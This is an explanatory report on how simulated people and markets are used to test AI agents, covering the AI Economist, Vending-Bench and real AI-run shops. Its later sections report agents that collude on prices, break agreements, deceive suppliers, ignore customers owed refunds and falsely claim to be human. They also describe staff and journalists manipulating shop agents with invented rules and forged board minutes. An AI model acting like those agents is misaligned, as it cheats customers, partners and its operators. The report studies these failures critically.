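*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) tested whether groups of simulated people reproduce the results of two well-known experiments. In the first, a bystander sees someone refuse to share money and can pay to punish that person. A newcomer then decides how much money to entrust to the bystander. People entrusted more to bystanders who had punished, and those bystanders returned a larger share.

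Without personas, every simulated bystander punished. With personas and an instruction to consider what kind of person the partner was, the simulation reproduced both findings. Simulated newcomers sent 50% of their money to punishers and 41% to others, compared with 62% and 45% among people. The amounts sent to punishers varied much less among simulated newcomers, with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points, compared with 37.4 among people.

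The second experiment is closer to the refund shop's problem because players can take advantage of one another. Four players each have 10 points and decide how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each point returns only half a point to the player who contributed it, so a selfish player gives nothing. Among people, contributions fell from round to round in the basic game. They were higher when players could warn others about selfish partners, and highest when players could also vote to exclude someone.

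The simulated players who had done well in the first experiment reproduced only three of six patterns in the second. Their contributions did not fall in the basic game, so they never learned to free-ride on the others. Cross and colleagues then added a prompt asking each player for the best strategy to maximise its long-term earnings. The simulation reproduced five of the six patterns with this prompt, including the fall in contributions. When they used a prompt about emotions instead, contributions rose in every version of the game.

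A developer can therefore get simulated people to discover selfish behaviour by telling them to look for it, but the developer then decides how hard they look, which is part of what the test was supposed to measure. Cross and colleagues also chose the prompts by checking which ones reproduced the published results, and they counted an effect as a match if it had the right direction and was statistically significant. Their new predictions are a better test. For example, they predict that 64.8% of bystanders punish when others will know about it and 48.9% when nobody will, but they have not yet tested this on people.

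Pham and colleagues cite similar evidence from simulations of laboratory markets. Some markets had positive feedback, in which expecting a higher price pushes the price up, and others had negative feedback, in which it pushes the price down. The simulated traders reproduced the broad differences between the two kinds of market but used a narrower range of strategies than human traders.

### How researchers check group simulations

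Most group simulations have less support than these. Larooij and Törnberg's (2025) review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, found that many studies relied only on people's impression that the simulated behaviour was believable. Even the most rigorous checks did not adequately establish that a model's output was accurate enough for its intended purpose (operational validity). The polite characters in Park's simulated town were believable, but believability is a weak test because language models write fluent explanations whether or not people would act the same way.

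Language models also have problems that older agent-based models did not. Dave and colleagues summarise the criticism that language models are opaque, vary their answers from run to run and have cultural biases, which makes results harder to reproduce and explain. Some researchers therefore recommend a hybrid, in which written rules govern some behaviour and language models the rest. The refund shop could use language models for the conversations and a rule, which the shop can inspect and vary, to set how quickly customers pass on a successful story.

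### Results that depend on wording or model

A simulation may also give a different answer if its instructions are formatted differently. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. They described the same strategic, payoff-maximising person in plain prose and in a bulleted list, and ran each version 30 times.

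| Model | Difference in cooperation between persona formats (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 |

With GPT-5.2, the players described in the list cooperated less. A researcher could have concluded that strategic people learn to cooperate, or the opposite, depending on whether the description was in prose or a list. Describing the game in moral terms also raised cooperation, while changing how the players saw the history of earlier rounds had little effect.

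Ye and colleagues distinguish changes of representation, such as prose or a list, from changes of design, such as who can communicate with whom. In their second simulation, 100 simulated users discussed AI regulation on a social network. Showing each user ten posts instead of five, a change of design, increased the share of contact that was between users who agreed from 54.2% to 56.8%. Real users may also react to a longer feed, so this could be a finding about social networks. The reversal in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a fault of the simulation, because a change of representation such as a bulleted list should not change people's character.

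They recommend robustness audits, in which researchers repeat a simulation with different wording, settings and models and report which conclusions hold. Exploratory work needs only modest checks, claims about why something happens need more, and claims about the effect of a policy need the most. This partly answers the objection that audits cost too much, since a developer can concentrate on the choices most likely to change the conclusion. The refund shop could rewrite its customers' personas in two or three formats and check whether the same version of its agent still performs best.

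An audit can show that a result is unreliable, but a result that passes can still be wrong. Manning and Horton cite a study in which several models kept choosing 19 in the 11-20 game despite different prompts, demographic personas and additional training, although most people choose another number. Ye and colleagues accept that even well-audited simulations may be weaker evidence than experiments with people.

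Defenders of the method accept the need for checks. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) define the method's aim as generating "accurate and verifiable data" that researchers can use as if it came from human participants. They argue for how such simulations could be developed, so the failures of current ones do not refute their position. Manning and Horton's 1,500-game experiment is good evidence for it, because their simulated players improved on untuned ones in games for which no human data had existed.

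Simulations of how people will exploit an unreleased agent are harder to verify, because there is no human behaviour to compare them with yet. A shop could borrow Manning and Horton's procedure by fitting simulated customers to real reactions to one past change in its service, then checking them against reactions to a second. If the forecast for the second change is wrong, the shop has little reason to trust a forecast for the new agent. An accurate forecast would give the shop some evidence about customers' first reactions, but checking forecasts of tricks that take weeks to develop would require records covering weeks.

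## Simulated taxpayers who learn to avoid an AI's tax rules

Most of the simulated people described so far start each conversation afresh, so they cannot learn over time how to take advantage of a new system. Researchers at the software company Salesforce and at Harvard University built a population that learns over time, in a project called the AI Economist. An AI called the planner sets income tax rates, and simulated workers learn by trial and error how to do well under them. The planner corresponds to the agent under test, and the workers to the simulated population.

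### A small economy with ten tax years

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, describe a grid of 25 by 25 squares on which four workers gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house uses one unit of each material and earns its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the worker's skill. Every action also costs effort, and building costs ten times as much as taking a step. A worker's reward is the change in its utility,

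u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the worker's coins, L is its total effort so far and η is 0.23. With this value, the first 100 coins add 45.0 to utility and the next 100 add only 31.8, so a worker has less reason to keep working as it gets richer. Without taxes, the least skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials while the most skilled one bought them and built houses, although nobody had assigned these roles.

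A game lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and shares it equally among the workers. The planner sees everyone's income and possessions but not their skill or effort.

The planner's main objective is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and for N workers it equals

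equality = 1 − D / [(N − 1) × total coins]

where D is the sum of the differences between every pair of workers. It is 1 if all have the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

Suppose four workers earn 100, 200, 300 and 600 coins, for a total of 1,200. The six pairwise differences in earnings add up to 1,600, so equality is 1 − 1,600/3,600 = 0.56, and the score, equality times total earnings, is 667. The planner introduces a 30% tax, and the most skilled worker cuts their earnings to 500. After redistribution the workers have 152.5, 222.5, 292.5 and 432.5 coins. Equality is now 0.72, and the score rises to 797 even though total earnings fell by 100 coins. If all four had instead cut their earnings by a third, the same tax would have lowered the score to 551. A planner that misjudges how workers react can therefore choose a tax that lowers its own score. The score also ignores effort,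 so Zheng and colleagues used a second objective, the sum of the workers' utilities with more weight on poorer workers.

### Training the planner and the workers together

The workers and the planner learn at the same time by reinforcement learning, at two levels. At the inner level, workers learn what to do under the current taxes. At the outer level, the planner learns which taxes produce the best score given what the workers do.

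All the workers share one neural network and behave differently only because each has its own skill and surroundings, so a trick that one worker discovers becomes available to the others. In the refund shop, this would be like every customer hearing the empty-parcel story soon after the first one tried it. Such a population can show that a trick exists, but not how long real customers would take to spread it.

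Training the workers and the planner together is unstable because each keeps changing the other's problem. Early in training, the planner sets rates almost at random. A worker that is penalised for effort and then loses most of its income to tax may learn to do nothing, and the planner then learns from workers who do nothing. The peer-reviewed version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes three remedies. Workers first practise without taxes for 50 million steps, while the penalty for effort gradually rises to its full level. Taxes then start under a low cap, which also rises gradually. Finally, the planner is rewarded for varying its rates, so that workers experience many different taxes before it starts to optimise at about 30 million steps. The planner's score still swung widely early in training, and it failed to improve if the planner started optimising too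 soon.

A developer testing a finished agent has an easier task, because the agent can stay fixed while only the population learns. Some instability remains because the simulated people also react to one another.

### Gains over the Saez formula

The researchers compared the planner with no taxes, with the US federal rates of 2018 and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. For an income z, the formula sets the marginal rate (the tax on the next coin earned) at

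τ(z) = [1 − G(z)] / [1 − G(z) + a(z) · e(z)]

where G(z) is the weight that society gives to people who earn more than z, a(z) describes the shape of the income distribution, and e(z) is the elasticity, roughly the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each coin. If G is 0.4, a is 2 and e is 0.87, the rate is 26%. If e is 3, it is 9%.

| Version | Economy | Planner's gain over Saez, equality × productivity | Planner's gain over Saez, weighted utility |
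|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 workers | 16% | – |
| 2022 | 4 workers | more than 12% | more than 8% |
| 2022 | 10 workers | 8.6% | 2% |

In the 2020 version, the planner also raised equality by 47% compared with no taxes, while productivity fell by 11%.

The two elasticities in the example come from the 2022 study. A standard statistical estimate from the workers' incomes gave about 0.87, but the Saez formula produced the best results with a value of about 3. The formula assumes that people respond independently, while these workers trade with one another. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone, and the two least skilled workers earned less although the rate did not apply to them. The study used the formula's best elasticity for each objective, so a poor estimate does not explain the planner's advantage. In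 a simpler economy, in which 100 workers each choose their hours once and do not affect one another, the planner set almost the same taxes as the formula. This is good evidence that the training works where theory supplies the right answer.

The researchers measured the gains on the same workers the planner had trained with, so the gains are narrower than the percentages suggest. The Saez formula also does not directly maximise equality times productivity. In one of the six layouts tested in 2022, the planner's score on that objective was not significantly different from that of the US federal rates.

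### Earning a lot one year and little the next

Without being programmed to do so, the workers learned to reduce their tax by alternating between years of high and low income. Under a simplified schedule that taxes the first 100 coins of each year at 50% and anything above that at 10%, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 50 + 50 = 100 coins in tax. One who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50 + 10 = 60 on the same total income.

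Shifting income this way lowers a worker's tax only if the rate falls at higher incomes. If the two rates were swapped, the steady worker would pay 20 coins and the other would pay 60. So the workers shifted income under the Saez taxes and the AI planner's taxes, which both had lower rates on some higher incomes, but not under the federal rates, which rise with income. The AI planner lost revenue to this but still collected more than the other tax systems.

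This result matters more for testing than the gains over Saez. A replay of old tax returns would have kept every income the same and overestimated the revenue. The economist Robert Lucas similarly objected to forecasting from historical data because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Zheng and colleagues write that their framework avoids the Lucas critique by design. It does so for reactions the simulated workers can have, but real taxpayers can react in other ways.

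### Paid people in place of the simulated workers

The 2020 preprint also reports an experiment with people that the main text of the 2022 article leaves out. Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $5 plus a bonus that depended on their utility in the game. They played in groups of four under four tax systems: no taxes, the federal rates, the Saez taxes and a fixed schedule from the AI planner, nicknamed "Camelback" for its shape. Each game lasted five minutes and each tax year 30 seconds.

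The researchers had to change the game for human players. They removed trading because no interface they tried was usable enough, made building the only action that required effort, and showed players how many more houses they could profitably build. They also divided the tax bracket limits by three because people earned less than the simulated workers, but they did not retrain the planner.

On equality times productivity, Camelback did about as well as the Saez and federal taxes and significantly better than no taxes. In a second batch of games, it did significantly better than all three on the utility measure that favours poorer players. These results are encouraging for a schedule that came entirely from simulation, but they do not confirm the 16% gain. The researchers had chosen Camelback from the schedules that matched or beat the others in simulation, where it only performed comparably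 to the Saez taxes. They also excluded 14 of the 125 games, in which players earned fewer than 1,000 coins in total. Many of those games probably had connection problems, but low earnings can also be a reaction to taxes, so excluding them could bias the comparison.

Unlike the simulated workers, some people blocked others from areas with wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which made total earnings vary widely from game to game. The simulated workers could have used their houses as barriers but did not learn to. Zheng and colleagues partly attribute this difference to the lack of a market in the games with people, since a worker who can buy materials from others has less reason to shut them out. Training simulated workers without a market would test that explanation, but the preprint reports no such run. It also does not report whether people alternated high and low incomes. They had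 little chance to learn to, because each game had only ten half-minute tax years and they were told not to communicate.

### Reactions outside the list of actions

A worker in the 2022 version has 50 possible actions: four moves, 44 kinds of buying or selling offer, building a house and doing nothing. Workers can time their income by building many houses in one year and none in the next, but they cannot hide it, because the program records every coin. The researchers call this timing "tax gaming" and distinguish it from evasion. Because workers cannot evade tax, the absence of evasion in the results is no evidence that the planner's taxes discourage it. Real taxpayers can also move abroad, work for cash or campaign against the tax.

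The refund shop faces the same limit. If its simulated customers can only write messages, they may discover the empty-parcel story after enough attempts, but they can't open a second account, however long they train. Training could show whether a second account is profitable for customers, but only if someone first thinks to add that action.

### More than one stable outcome

Training can also settle on one stable outcome when others exist. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review, explains that when private and common interests conflict, there are often several Nash equilibria, outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone. People who share a fishery, for example, may all limit their catch and preserve it, or all overfish until it collapses.

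Suppose a customer who falsely claims a refund for an empty parcel gains €20 if the claim succeeds and loses €50 if the shop exposes it, and the shop can investigate 20 such claims a day. If one customer lies, the shop investigates and the customer loses €50. If 100 lie, each has only a 20% chance of exposure and gains 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = €6 on average. Lying is profitable on average once more than 70 customers do it, so universal honesty and universal lying are both stable. Simulated customers who start out honest and experiment one at a time will stay honest, and the test will look reassuring even though real customers who read the same social media post could all start lying within a day.

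Zheng and colleagues checked how much the taxes depended on chance by repeating the training five or ten times in each setting. The planner's tax schedules differed by a median distance of 0.15 between runs in the same setting and 0.57 between settings, so repeated runs gave similar results. But every run began with workers who had learned to work without taxes and then introduced taxes in the same gradual way, so other starting points could still lead to different schedules. Zheng and colleagues describe mapping the equilibria of such games as a substantial challenge. A developer can at least start training with populations that have different habits, including one in which a tax-avoidance trick is already common.

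### Language models as taxpayers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained workers with up to 100 copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each has a persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as punishment for success, and a skill level drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. Another copy acts as the planner. The models learn only "in context", meaning their instructions include the results of earlier choices but the models themselves don't change.

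The workers are more varied than before, but each chooses only its weekly hours, from 0 to 100. Its income is its skill multiplied by those hours. There is no market, so the simulation cannot reproduce one of the AI Economist's most useful findings, that a tax on a rich worker can reduce a poorer worker's sales.

When workers could also vote each year on who should set the taxes, two members of a three-person society repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. The paper compares this to the tyranny of the majority. Testing the planner only on workers who choose their hours would not have revealed this strategy.

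In the version with personas, the language-model planner raised welfare by 93% compared with US federal rates. A search for better taxes, starting from the planner's own solution, raised it by 114%. Karten and colleagues say in their abstract that the planner improved on Saez taxes, but in their results it fell 10% to 35% short of the best Saez taxes. The 93% gain also depends on an assumed penalty for dissatisfaction. The model judges whether each persona is content with its taxes, and a worker who is not loses utility, with the penalty set so that being one bracket out of line halves the worker's utility. When the prompt left out a sentence with the instruction to return to taxes that had worked well, the planner's result fell from 84.9% of the best known welfare to 63.0%.

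The validation is weaker than the AI Economist's because Karten and colleagues report no experiment with people. The simulated incomes match census data closely, but the researchers fitted the workers' skills to those data, so the match shows only that the simulated workers start out resembling real ones, not how they react to taxes. The comparisons with Saez and federal taxes measure how well the planner does among simulated workers. Language models often choose differently from people in strategic games, so researchers still need to test whether a real entrepreneur or teacher would change their hours as the persona does when the tax changes.

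## A simulated shop and the real shops run by the same kind of agent

No government has adopted the AI planner's taxes, so nobody can compare its simulated gains with the behaviour of real taxpayers. A small shop is easier to test both in simulation and in reality. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending business in early 2025 and then let similar agents run real vending machines and shops. Agents lost track of their business over long runs in both settings. But real customers also talked the agent into giving its stock away, which simulated customers couldn't do because they could only buy or not buy.

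### How the simulated business works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives the agent under test $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots. The agent pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it cannot pay for ten days in a row. It can search the internet, send emails and keep notes. A second agent stands in for a human helper, restocking the machine, collecting cash and changing prices when told to. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, or about 25 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens, so it has to rely on its notes for anything older.

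Language models simulate the suppliers. When the agent writes to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply the next day, using facts about that company from the internet. Goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them.

The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity e, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. Backlund and Petersson describe the calculation in words, which amount roughly to

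sales = base × [1 + e × (p − p_ref) / p_ref] × m

where p is the agent's price, p_ref is the reference price, and m combines the effects of the weekday, month, weather and variety of products. The program then adds random noise. Suppose a drink costs the agent $1 and normally sells 8 cans a day at $2, with an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.50 the price is 25% too high, sales fall by 37.5% to 5 cans, and daily profit falls from $8 to $7.50.

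These customers respond to the price, the choice of products and whether the machine is stocked. They can't write to the agent, ask for a discount or tell a friend about one. The score is the agent's net worth at the end of the run, which includes its cash, the money still in the machine and the unsold goods at their wholesale price.

### The first results and one human player

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times in early 2025. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played the agent's part for five hours through a chat interface.

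| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The human baseline is weak because it comes from one run by one person. That run also covered only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's runs averaged at least 86. The person earned about $5.10 a day and o3-mini at most $4.70, so o3-mini's lead over the person comes from running longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead is too large for extra time to explain, but only three of its five runs made money.

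Every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually for the same reason. The agent treated an order as delivered on the morning of its expected delivery date, then got an error when it told its helper to restock. A person would have checked again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, saw that it was still paying the $2 fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of cheating it and demanded compensation within one second.

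Backlund and Petersson checked whether these breakdowns began when the agent's 30,000-token memory filled up. Across models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the memory filled up was only 0.167, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. In a test with GPT-4o mini, a larger memory made results worse.

### Dishonest suppliers and rival machines

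Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives agents a full simulated year and scores them only on their final bank balance. The company used lessons from its real vending machines to make the simulation harder. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods after a deal, deliveries come late, and trusted suppliers go out of business. Unhappy customers can write to the agent and demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders.

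In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. These scores are not comparable with those of 2025 because the run length, scoring and tools all changed. The best agents work at a steady rate throughout the year with no sign of decline, so the most visible failure of 2025 has largely disappeared among them. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark takes its figures from the same leaderboard, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

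A version called Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own machine. In July 2026, according to the Russian edition of Inc., GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15 and then charged $2.14 itself. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors over six games. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three newer models did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for.

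The Arena adds rivals who can exploit an agent, but it changes the customers much less. When Opus 5 ran its machine alone, it deliberately ignored customers who were owed refunds, and its score was a record at the time. If the simulation barely penalizes ignoring customers, its scoring may reward an agent for treating honest people badly. The models also knew they were in a simulation. Andon Labs' researchers regard the episodes as individual observations, too few to firmly rank the models by trustworthiness.

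Other simulated shops have followed. *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates vending at several sites, lists benchmarks for a supermarket, single online stores and groups of stores that share a warehouse.

### The office shop at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the goods, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, the office's chat service. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and played the wholesalers without telling the agent, so the suppliers were still simulated, but by people.

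The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions, but employees talked it into issuing discount codes, which others used to lower prices they had already been quoted. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others began to order metal cubes, which the agent priced below cost without checking what they cost. It also gave some goods away, including a cube.

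When an employee asked why the shop offered a staff discount although 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius agreed to end discounts but was offering them again within days. It also ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the shop lost money.

Some failures resembled those in the simulation. For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It later claimed to be a person who would wear a blue blazer to deliver goods. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to company security, much as the simulated shopkeeper had written to the FBI. But simulated customers could not ask for discounts, so the benchmark could not have measured how readily the agent granted them.

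By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

### Better tools and new tricks

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting. Anthropic added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive and opened shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

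After Seymour became chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. However, refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A developer who counted only discounts would have thought the agent much firmer than it was. Seymour used the same underlying model as the agent it supervised, so it had many of the weaknesses it was meant to correct.

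Employees then tried more elaborate tricks than asking for a lower price. One persuaded both agents to lock in a price for onions to be delivered months later, but the plan ended when a colleague pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg". The agent accepted this, but a further request to change the name to "Big Mihir" confused it, and people had to intervene after it announced that an employee called Mihir had become the actual chief executive.

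Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused much of this generosity. The same training probably makes simulated customers too polite, so a test in which language models play both the shopkeeper and the customers could hide the weakness.

### Nearly 70 journalists

In November 2025, Anthropic lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after the machine, describes the three-week trial in an article republished by To Vima. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 at a time without approval.

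With only a few people in the chat, the first version, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. One persuaded the agent, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. When another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, it set every price to zero. It also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

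After a week, Anthropic brought in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a second agent, Seymour Cash. The new version refused discounts until the journalist behind the Soviet story produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted this, and everything was free again.

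The journalists had an advantage because there were many of them. If each of 70 people had only a 2% chance of finding an argument that worked, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%. Once one person gets the prices to zero, everyone benefits, just as every dishonest customer of the refund shop benefits from the first empty-parcel story. The second agent also faced customers who had practised on the first for a week, so it may have been better than the first even though it failed too.

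Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost its priorities because its memory had filled with conversation. That is possible, but the 2025 simulations had found little connection between full memory and breakdown. A customer who keeps arguing for 140 messages may also succeed through persistence alone.

### A shop open to the public

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a credit card and a shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It hired human staff and chose the stock. Customers had to ask Luna for prices over a telephone in the shop, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish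 article based on reporting by the New York Times.

After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the shop's $100,000 remained. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts revenue at about $20,000 and the cost of the AI at roughly the same. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* instead reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, possibly because someone confused the money left with the money lost. Five months' rent and the AI bill come to $57,500, or $37,500 after revenue. That is nearly all of the smaller loss, which leaves almost nothing for stock or wages. Andon Labs pays the workers, so the remaining balance probably doesn't reflect all the shop's costs.

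Luna's best-documented problems were with staff rather than customers. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended firing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its policies, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close.

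This is a less obvious form of the simulation's earlier failure, with a newer model. Vending-Bench's simulated helper always carried out instructions, so the benchmark could not test whether an agent can manage people who arrive late and ask for favours. Andon Labs could use Luna's message logs to see whether employees came later or asked for more once they learned that Luna never objected.

Andon Market provides less evidence about manipulation by customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a visitor in September found no customers in the shop. Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports strong business two weeks after Mona took over, but curiosity about an AI manager may explain much of that.

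### Which failures the simulation had shown

The last column of the table covers the additions that Andon Labs has announced for Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena.

| Problem | Vending-Bench, 2025 | Real shops | Later simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loses track of the business | Common | Yes, including at Andon Market | Rare in the best models |
| Customers bargain for discounts | Not possible | Yes | Refund demands, but no announced bargaining |
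| Customers invent rules or authority | Not possible | Yes | Not announced |
| Customers build on each other's tricks | Not possible | Yes | Not announced |
| Suppliers deceive the agent | Not a designed feature | Not a main problem in the published accounts | Yes |
| Staff need managing | Not possible | Yes, at Andon Market | Not announced |

The first simulation was therefore useful for predicting problems with long-run reliability, but not with persuasion, because its customers had no way to persuade the agent. It also overestimated profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its starting money on average in the simulation, while its successor lost money in the office shop.

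The later simulations became more realistic mainly in their suppliers, probably because a dishonest supplier has a measurable effect on the bank balance and is therefore easy to score. A customer with forged board minutes is harder to write in advance, but developers can add one now that the journalists have invented it. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that Andon Labs has already done something similar with Luna's staff, replaying the dismissal to seven models. Such replays would show only whether a new agent resists a known trick.

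### How far the comparison holds

The simulated and real shops differed in more than their customers. The best model in the 2025 paper was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the first office shop used Claude Sonnet 3.7 with different tools and instructions. Between the two office phases, Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and management, so it cannot say exactly how much each change contributed to the improvement. Some of the improvement may also have come from easier customers, since Anthropic acknowledges that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

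The customers were also unusual. Anthropic's staff test AI systems for a living, and the journalists knew that the agent was there to be tested. Both groups had little to lose by lying to it, and the newspaper gained a story. The trials probably overstate how often ordinary shoppers would try to deceive an agent, but they may understate how persistent professional fraudsters would be. Fraudsters would also keep a successful trick secret rather than share it in the shop's group chat.

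The loss at Andon Market doesn't show that Luna would do badly on Vending-Bench. The shop's rent is about $250 a day, compared with $2 in the simulation, and a human manager might have lost money there too. Real agents also get help from people, which can make a shop look more reliable than the agent running it. At Andon Market, software checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts Andon Labs, whose staff have stepped in several times over labour rules. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent's instructions rule out any help.

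A cleaner test would run the same agent, with the same instructions, in the simulated shop and the real one at the same time. Some of the real customers would also talk to the agent in the simulated shop, to separate their effect from that of the rent, goods and helpers. Anthropic instead concluded in its second report that simulations "only get you so far", and gave the shop to people it did not employ.

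## Simulated markets in which every participant is an AI agent

In the simulated shops, formulas and language models stood in for people. Some agents will deal mainly with other agents, for example when a customer's assistant orders food from a restaurant's assistant. A developer can test these agents with the same language models that will take part in the real market. This makes a realistic simulation much easier to build, because a model that writes messages too long and polite for a human customer may still match the customer's agent exactly. The developer still has to guess which models people will use, what instructions they will give them, and how they will change both in response to the new agent.

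### Ordering dinner from 300 businesses

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built by researchers at Microsoft. Each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent, and both are language models. Agents can search for businesses, send messages, propose orders, pay for proposed orders and check for replies, but only the customers' agents search and pay. In one scenario, a customer named Alice Babel wants a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches, asks some restaurants what they offer, receives proposals with prices and pays for one.

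The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all of them invented. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one set of experiments and building contractors in another. A purchase gives the customer the utility

U = V × F − P

where P is the price, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. A $10 plate at the right restaurant is then worth $12 to Alice, and the same plate at a restaurant without live music is worth −$10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases.

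The commercial models did better than a rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores the other requirements. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches so they did not have to search, several models came close to the highest possible welfare.

### More choice and worse purchases

The agents made worse purchases when they received longer lists of search results. Microsoft's post about the same experiments, *Magentic Marketplace*, gives approximate welfare for five models, out of a maximum of about 2,200.

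| Model | Welfare with 3 search results | Welfare with 100 search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

The post's text gives 1,400 for GPT-5 with 100 results, but its chart shows about 1,100, which matches the 44% drop that Bansal and colleagues report. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use.

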